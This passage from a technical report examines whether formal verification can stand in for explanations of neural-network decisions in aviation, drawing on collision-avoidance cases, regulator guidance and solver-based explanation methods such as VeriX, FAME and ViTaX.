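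| Designer | Does the network rely on the right inputs? | weeks or months | little, unless the property was written to test this |
| Certifier | Can the network ever break this rule? | months | a direct answer |
| Investigator | What led to this advisory, and could it happen again? | months or years | a way to rule out some causes |

Cima and colleagues use "explanation" more broadly than Miller. They count evidence that a network learned from suitable data, and will perform well on new data, as an explanation of the whole system. They argue that this explanation is stronger than any comparable one for complex human decisions, because nobody can fully explain how the brain reaches them. By that definition, a solver's proof could also be part of an explanation, but of why a certifier should approve the network. When a system fails, Cima and colleagues want more than an assurance that the failure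 fell within the permitted rate.

Designers can learn from a single output. For example, a Daedalean network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on that shape. A proof that the network still reports a helicopter when the pixels change slightly would not reveal this mistake, and the same property might hold for the image of the cone.

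However, explanations can mislead. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. If the map really describes what the network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Cima and colleagues cite a study that used tests like this one, in which two methods passed but guided backpropagation failed. They warn that applying techniques blindly can create unfounded confidence.

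### What the regulators say

Neither regulator treats a mathematical proof as a substitute for explaining a system to the people who use it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists transparency and explainability separately from AI assurance, which covers evidence that a system works safely. EASA says users, organisations and authorities should get enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context", so a pilot in a conflict can be given a different explanation from an investigator.

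EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they handle alerts, explanations, manual override and training, and whether the human's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

EASA is still changing its detailed guidance, and in June 2026 it published a third version of its AI concept paper for comment. According to EASA, this version also covers advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or not present at all. Even with nobody on board, investigators and regulators will still need to know why the system decided as it did. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each domain, so pilots' and controllers' systems may eventually have to meet different ones.

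The FAA's 2024 roadmap says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system, and that such explanations don't readily extend to AI. It adds that nothing beyond a trained system's inputs and outputs can explain its internal dynamics. That is probably too strong, since engineers can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but they usually lack a way to connect those numbers to a requirement.

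The roadmap lists explainability as a subject for research and doesn't require a system to give reasons for individual decisions. It says that pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works, what modes it has and how it can malfunction. It also insists that they see AI as a system, not as another person they can reason or negotiate with.

### Can people tell what a formal rule guarantees?

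Someone who offers a proof in place of an explanation assumes that people will at least understand the rule it proves. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) tested a similar assumption about signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must happen over time. An STL rule could require a robot to reach a flag within 20 steps and stay clear of certain squares throughout.

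The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods. After an introduction with practice questions, each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed the starting positions and a set of rules for the blue team. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that obeys the rules wins the game.
- No plan can obey the rules.
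- Some plans obey the rules but lose.

The participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always chose the first answer would have averaged 50 per cent.

Participants tended to approve the rules whether or not the rules were adequate. Most answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. This bias is worrying in safety work, where checking is meant to find what the rules have missed. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants may have stopped as soon as they found one winning plan.

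People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

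Siu and colleagues also found 25 earlier papers that claimed people could interpret this kind of logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Results were better in some studies of people with training. In one, students on a formal specification course recognised symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

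The study is a limited guide to aviation. Its participants had little practice with the game, had little to lose from a wrong answer, and weren't judging explanations of a neural network's decisions. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the results predict how well people would check real robots. Most ACAS Xu rules are also easier to read than STL because they concern a single moment. Even so, a certifier has to judge whether a set of rules is enough to keep an aircraft safe, which is much like the task in the experiment.

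Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of behaviour alongside the rules that permit it. Solvers would suit this task well because they could search for examples that obey every rule but still end badly, which participants in the study tended to overlook.

### The case for a guarantee without reasons

Pilots already follow collision advisories without hearing the reasons. TCAS, the system on today's airliners, typically gives an advisory 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest to each other. Its designers assume the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. If the pilot spent another five seconds reading a reason, an aircraft that should be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would climb 125 feet less. That is more than the 100 feet of vertical separation used to define a near mid-air collision.

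A reason could also lead a pilot to do the wrong thing. When two aircraft both carry TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. This works best if both crews comply. A pilot who finds the reason unconvincing may do something else, which can make a safe pair of manoeuvres dangerous. A convincing reason may also be false. Miller points out that someone who wants to win trust may prefer a persuasive explanation to the true one. A guarantee that engineers have checked before the flight takes no time to read and doesn't depend on the pilot's judgement under stress.

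Pilots could still ask for reasons after landing, when a delay would do no harm.

This argument is strong for the seconds after an advisory, but it depends on a much broader guarantee than solvers have provided so far. Pilots would want to know that following the system's advice keeps them safe in any encounter. The ACAS Xu proofs cover selected situations, and Bak and Tran found that the original networks can cause collisions. A crew told only that "the network has been verified" could easily think the proofs cover more than they do.

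### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The controller, unaware of these advisories, told the Tupolev crew again to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen 36 seconds after the advisories began. All 71 people on board died.

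In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instructions even after a TCAS advisory to climb. The investigators also criticised the international rules and the manuals as incomplete and partly contradictory about the use of TCAS.

An advisory that gave its reason, such as "Climb, because the other aircraft has been told to descend", would have given the Tupolev crew an important fact that they didn't have. But they would have had to take it in while a controller was urging them to descend. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority would have worked without any further information. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

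For pilots, Überlingen mostly supports the case for obeying TCAS promptly. It also shows the limits of a guarantee that covers only the advice. TCAS gave the two crews compatible instructions, and the Boeing crew followed theirs, but they died because the Tupolev crew did not. The controller also needed to know what TCAS had advised, though not why. If the controller had known that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, he might not have repeated the order to descend.

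Pilots can also need an explanation of a system before they fly with it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash, and Indonesian investigators concluded that this omission had made it harder for the crew to respond. Neither MCAS nor TCAS is a neural network, but pilots also need training on how systems that use neural networks work. The FAA also demands that pilots understand how automation operates and malfunctions.

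### What investigators would be missing

Investigators have time to study the reasons for a decision, and they need to understand them to prevent another accident. TCAS can reverse its advisories, but it did not at Überlingen, even though the Tupolev was descending against its advisory. Because people had written the logic as rules, engineers could examine the conditions for a reversal and change them. A later version, 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory and can reverse both advisories if one is not.

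A neural network has no such rule to find and amend. If the aircraft recorded the network's inputs, investigators could run the same network on them to reproduce the advisory, then change one input at a time and see when the advice changes. This would be fairly easy with the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, although it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. A camera image has far too many pixels to test this way, and changing a single one would rarely mean anything.

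An existing proof could help investigators narrow the search for a fault. If the crew saw "clear of conflict" but the recorded inputs lie in a region where the network provably never gives that advisory, the fault must lie elsewhere, for example in the display, in a network on board that differed from the verified one, or in the proof itself. But if the advisory broke no proved rule, the proof would give investigators no leads. They would have to work out which inputs the decision depended on, and a solver can help with that only if they give it a different query.

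## Can a solver produce explanations that carry a guarantee?

For a single network decision, a solver can find a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. A pilot or investigator could use this guarantee. But one decision often has several such sets, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one answers their question. For camera images, each set usually contains hundreds of pixels.

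### Freeing one feature at a time

Suppose a small collision avoidance network receives three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the distance d to the intruder, the closing speed c and the intruder's bearing b. It computes

y = max(0, 1.5 − 2d) + max(0, c − 0.3)

and advises a turn if y is at least 0.5. The bearing has no weight. In one encounter, d = 0.2 and c = 0.9, so y = 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 and the network advises a turn.

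A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the decision. For an input v with decision N(v), the set E is sufficient if

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in E, then N(x) = N(v).

In the research literature, a set of feature values that guarantees a classifier's prediction is called an "abductive explanation". *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) treats it as an answer to why the classifier made that prediction. The full set of features always guarantees the prediction but explains nothing, so a useful explanation is also minimal, meaning that dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee.

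The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation. It starts with every feature fixed, frees one to take any value, and uses a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the decision cannot change, so the feature stays free and is left out of the explanation. If it returns SAT, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. It repeats this for each remaining feature, with all the dropped ones still free.

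The table shows two runs on the encounter above. Both test the bearing first, but they test the other two features in opposite orders.

| Run | Feature tested | Features free during the test | Lowest possible y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bearing | b | 1.7 | drop |
| 1 | closing speed | b, c | 1.1 | drop |
| 1 | distance | b, c, d | 0 | keep |
| 2 | bearing | b | 1.7 | drop |
| 2 | distance | b, d | 0.6 | drop |
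| 2 | closing speed | b, c, d | 0 | keep |

The first run gives the explanation {distance} and the second gives {closing speed}. One pass through the features is always enough, because if freeing a feature lets the decision change, freeing it later, when more features are free, will also let the decision change.

### Two correct answers

Both explanations are correct. At a distance of 0.2 the network advises a turn at any closing speed, and at a closing speed of 0.9 it advises a turn at any distance. Which explanation the solver returns depends only on the order of the tests. A pilot who can see that the intruder is close might want to hear about its speed, but the formula does not represent what the pilot already knows.

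A real network's decision can have far more sufficient reasons to choose from. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that one decision can have a very large number of them.

An investigator who changed one input at a time would instead conclude that the distance and the closing speed are each irrelevant, because changing either one alone never changes this advice. The advice changes only if both inputs do. By the informal definition of a cause that Miller recommends, the cause is therefore the two facts together, while a sufficient explanation needs only one of them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns that algorithms can make the same mistake. Two features can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", so it is unsafe to free both after testing each separately.

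Other encounters with the same network have only one minimal explanation:

| Distance | Closing speed | y | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | {distance} or {closing speed} |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | {distance} |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | {distance, closing speed} |

### What LIME and SHAP offer instead

Most explanation tools don't use a solver. LIME makes random changes to the input, records how the network responds, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output and a baseline and divides it among the features. Both are attribution methods, which score each feature by its influence.

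If the baseline for the first encounter is a distant intruder that is hardly closing (d = 1 and c = 0, which gives y = 0), SHAP attributes 1.1 to distance and 0.6 to closing speed. Many people would find this more informative than either sufficient explanation, since it includes both features and shows which contributed more.

But the scores don't show which features are enough to determine the decision. In the second encounter, closing speed gets a score of 0.2, although the network would advise a turn at that distance whatever the speed. In the third, each feature gets 0.3, and neither would be enough alone. For a large network, these methods also rely on samples, so they can miss inputs on which the network behaves differently.

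In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested Anchors for this weakness. Anchors is a related method that uses samples to look for almost sufficient features. They used it to explain decisions on 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs, then kept the explaining pixels and replaced the rest with parts of other images. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the sign explanations preserved the decision through all 1,000 replacements per image.

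### Explaining an image

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou as the verifier. It tests the pixels that seem to have the least influence first, since those are the easiest to drop. It lets the value of a freed pixel change by at most 5 per cent for the digits and 0.5 per cent for the traffic signs.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
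|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

VeriX gave the smallest explanations but took much longer. The size comparison is biased towards VeriX, though, because its guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels outside the explanation. Most of the Anchors explanations failed a test that replaced those pixels completely, and VeriX's guarantee doesn't cover such replacements.

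The explanation depends largely on the limit set on the changes. For one image of a zero, no change within a limit of 1 per cent could alter the decision, so every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. In the first encounter above, a limit of 0.1 on each feature would also give an empty explanation, since y could not fall below 1.4. For a given limit, the more clear-cut a decision is, the less an explanation of this kind contains.

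VeriX can show that a network relies on the absence of certain features. For a handwritten "2", the explanation includes black background pixels as well as the white strokes, because white pixels in those places could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". VeriX keeps a pixel when it finds a counterexample, an altered image that changes the network's decision, and it returns these counterexamples along with the explanation.

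Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, much like the one in GE's runway study. The network takes images from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 pixels. Because the output is a distance rather than a class, the solver checks whether the estimate can move by more than a set amount. In six examples, the estimates were within 20 centimetres of the true position. The explanations mostly followed the centre line and a more distant line. They also included an area at the bottom of the image with no line in it, presumably because a line there would mean the aircraft was somewhere else.

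This is useful evidence that the network relies on sensible parts of the scene. Wu and colleagues go further and suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. The guarantee doesn't support this, because it holds only while the explaining pixels keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too. *Abductive explanations for groups of similar samples* addresses this problem by requiring the explanation to hold even when the explaining features vary slightly, and it also uses Marabou for the checks.

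### The cost of so many queries

The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, so it needs five for an ACAS Xu network and 1,458 for a taxiing image. Today's tools could probably answer the five ACAS Xu queries within seconds or minutes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, say that poor scalability has held back formal explanations from the start, especially for deep networks.

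One remedy is to test several features together. If the verifier proves that the decision can't change when all the features in a group are free to vary, the algorithm drops the group after a single query. Otherwise, it uses a binary search to find a feature that it must keep. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues state in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that the number of queries then grows with the size of the explanation times the logarithm of the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, an explanation of 20 pixels would take roughly 200 queries. An explanation of 181 pixels could take more than 1,700, compared with 784 for testing each pixel in turn.

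Another remedy is a faster verifier that uses only linear bounds. If such a verifier can't answer a query, the algorithm has to keep the feature, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. When Wu and colleagues tried this on the digits, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell from 175 seconds to 106.

FAME, whose developers include two researchers at Airbus, makes better use of linear bounds. In the first encounter, y is 1.2 above the threshold for a turn. Freeing the closing speed can lower y by at most 0.6, and freeing the distance can lower it by at most 1.1. The margin of 1.2 is therefore enough to free either feature but not both, which could lower y by up to 1.7. FAME calculates these maximum reductions for all the features at once, then frees the features with the smallest reductions first, keeping the total within the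 margin. It then recalculates the bounds with those features free and tries to free more.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, on two fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
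| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations are sufficient but not always minimal. On the convolutional digit network, an exact solver reduced the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114, which brought the total time to 34 seconds. FAME also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, and the team believes these are the first formal explanations for such a complex network. These tests all used standard image collections, not aircraft data.

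None of these methods finds the smallest explanation. No feature can be removed from a minimal explanation, but a different set of features may be much smaller. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, and checking that just one set is sufficient takes a verification query. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) concludes that computing the smallest explanations is not realistic.

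It is easier to find out how much larger an explanation is than the smallest possible one. If changing one pixel alone can alter the decision, every sufficient explanation must contain that pixel. If changing two together can alter it, every sufficient explanation must contain at least one of them. Counting these cases gives a minimum size for any sufficient explanation. In a 2023 experiment on a digit network with 40 hidden nodes, the explanations found within an hour were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible.

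### Reasons that relate features to each other

A set of features cannot express a trade-off. In the third encounter, where d and c are both 0.6, the explanation {distance, closing speed} says only that both matter. A better answer would be that the network advises a turn whenever

c ≥ 2d − 0.7.

The further away the intruder is, the faster it must be closing for the inequality to hold. The rule is sound because a ReLU never returns less than its input, so y is at least (1.5 − 2d) + (c − 0.3), which is at least 0.5 whenever the inequality holds. The same rule covers all three encounters in the table.

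*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) computes explanations of this kind with an SMT solver. The solver first proves that the network cannot give a different decision for the exact input. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts a more general condition on the inputs from the proof, and this condition still guarantees the same decision. This is one of the few ways to get an explanation from the proof itself, and it takes only one query.

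The team tested the method on a network with 50 hidden nodes that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. The table gives averages per patient.

| Type of explanation | Conditions | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of features with fixed values | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Range of values for each feature | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

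The space explanations are quick to compute and usually cover more patients, but 51 inequalities are hard to read. One version of the method cut the number to about four but took 17 seconds per patient, and this reduction step ran out of time on larger networks. For a digit network with 200 hidden nodes, the explanations had 209 inequalities, or more than 67,000 in the most general version. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can be too complicated to read. *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by presenting the formulas geometrically.

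Looking at only two features at a time also helps. In one example, Labbaf and colleagues found that the network predicted a high risk as age rose and blood pressure fell. They consider this relationship intuitive, but a doctor might question it, because high blood pressure is normally the risk factor. The guarantee covers the network's behavior, so it would hold even if the network had learned something false about heart disease.

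### Asking about one dangerous mistake

Some wrong decisions matter much more than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is bad, but mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit could be fatal. A standard sufficient explanation must rule out every other decision, so the most easily confused alternative may determine which features it contains.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a system that lets the user name the dangerous alternative. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for that alternative. It then searches for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change slightly without the dangerous alternative overtaking the correct answer. Binary search keeps the number of queries small.

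ViTaX proves that the network does not make the named mistake when the chosen pixels change, whereas VeriX fixes the chosen pixels and proves that changing the others makes no difference. ViTaX's guarantee therefore shows how well the decision withstands changes to its most sensitive pixels, but not which pixels are enough to produce it. When Wang and colleagues kept the chosen pixels and replaced the rest with parts of images from the dangerous class, the network made the named mistake in 3 per cent of trials on digits and 30 per cent on traffic signs.

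On average, ViTaX selected 121 pixels in 12 seconds for digits and 31 pixels in 47 seconds for signs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VeriX selected 472 and 765 pixels and took 12 and 26 minutes. They present ViTaX's smaller sets as an advantage, but the two methods' set sizes measure different things. A small set from ViTaX can mean that the guarantee fails as soon as a few more pixels change, so a larger set may be better. The VeriX figures are also much worse than those its developers reported, probably because the networks and settings differed.

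The deletion algorithm can also explain why a network gave one advisory instead of another. To explain why a network advised "strong left" and not "clear of conflict", the solver would check only whether freeing a feature could produce "clear of conflict". Such questions are close to how people ask for reasons, and the explanation may need fewer features because it must rule out only one alternative.

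### Inputs that cannot occur

A freed feature can take values that make no physical sense in combination with the others, so the solver might keep a feature in the explanation only because of an encounter that could never happen. Liu raised the same problem about counterexamples.

The remedy is to add constraints that describe realistic inputs. Suppose intruders in the airspace of the third encounter always have a closing speed of at least 0.5. With the distance fixed at 0.6, y is then at least 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so distance alone is enough and the explanation shrinks from two features to one. But the guarantee now depends on the constraint and fails if a slower intruder appears.

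*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) reports two case studies in which constraints made some reasons smaller but increased the number of reasons. In one study, leaving the constraints out meant missing some reasons.

For images, nobody can write down constraints that separate real camera views from impossible ones. Limiting each pixel to a small change, as VeriX does, avoids the most absurd images. But it also excludes many realistic changes, such as a vehicle moving onto the runway.

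### Features that people can name

A list of 357 pixels is useless to a pilot. One response is to group neighbouring pixels into patches and free a whole patch at a time. In the 2023 experiment on digits and a similar one on clothing, this reduced the number of queries enough for every explanation to finish within an hour. The explanations contained more pixels but looked simpler. However, a patch still has no meaning in itself, and may cover half a runway marking and some grass.

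Another option is to build a network with an intermediate layer whose values stand for concepts people have chosen, such as "centre line visible". Kolárik and colleagues mention such networks as an alternative to logical explanations. A solver could in principle explain the decision in terms of those concepts, but it could not check whether the network had recognised them correctly in the image.

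Networks with a few measured inputs, such as Boeing's network for abandoning a landing, avoid the difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks do too, but an explanation of one of them could never include the previous advisory or the time until vertical separation is lost, because these only determine which of the 45 networks runs. Yet the networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory may be the main reason for a turn. To include these two values, the solver would have to treat them as additional features, and letting both take any value would mean checking all 45 networks.

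### Do these explanations help people?

It is unclear whether anyone has tested solver-generated explanations of neural networks with users. The experiments with VeriX and space explanations measured the explanations' size, computation time and coverage. The developers judged from examples whether the explanations made sense, but their judgment is weak evidence that a pilot or investigator would understand them.

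*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes experiments on other kinds of explanation with 1,150 people. Participants learned how an image classifier behaved, some while seeing explanations, and then tried to predict its decisions. In one case, people who saw explanations that carried no information about the classifier predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

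*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) tests explanations closer to the kind a solver produces. Participants sorted examples into classes using explanations from a logic program. Grouping details significantly improved understanding, and removing irrelevant details significantly reduced mental effort. These results give some support to explanations that are minimal or use higher-level features, but the study's explanations came from rules written by people, not from a trained network.

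A similar test would suit sufficient explanations. Someone who understands that the distance alone was enough should predict that the network would still advise a turn if the intruder were closing more slowly. They should also realise that they cannot infer from the explanation what the network would advise at a greater distance. An experiment could check whether investigators correctly predict the advice at the slower closing speed, and whether they wrongly assume that the features left out had no influence.
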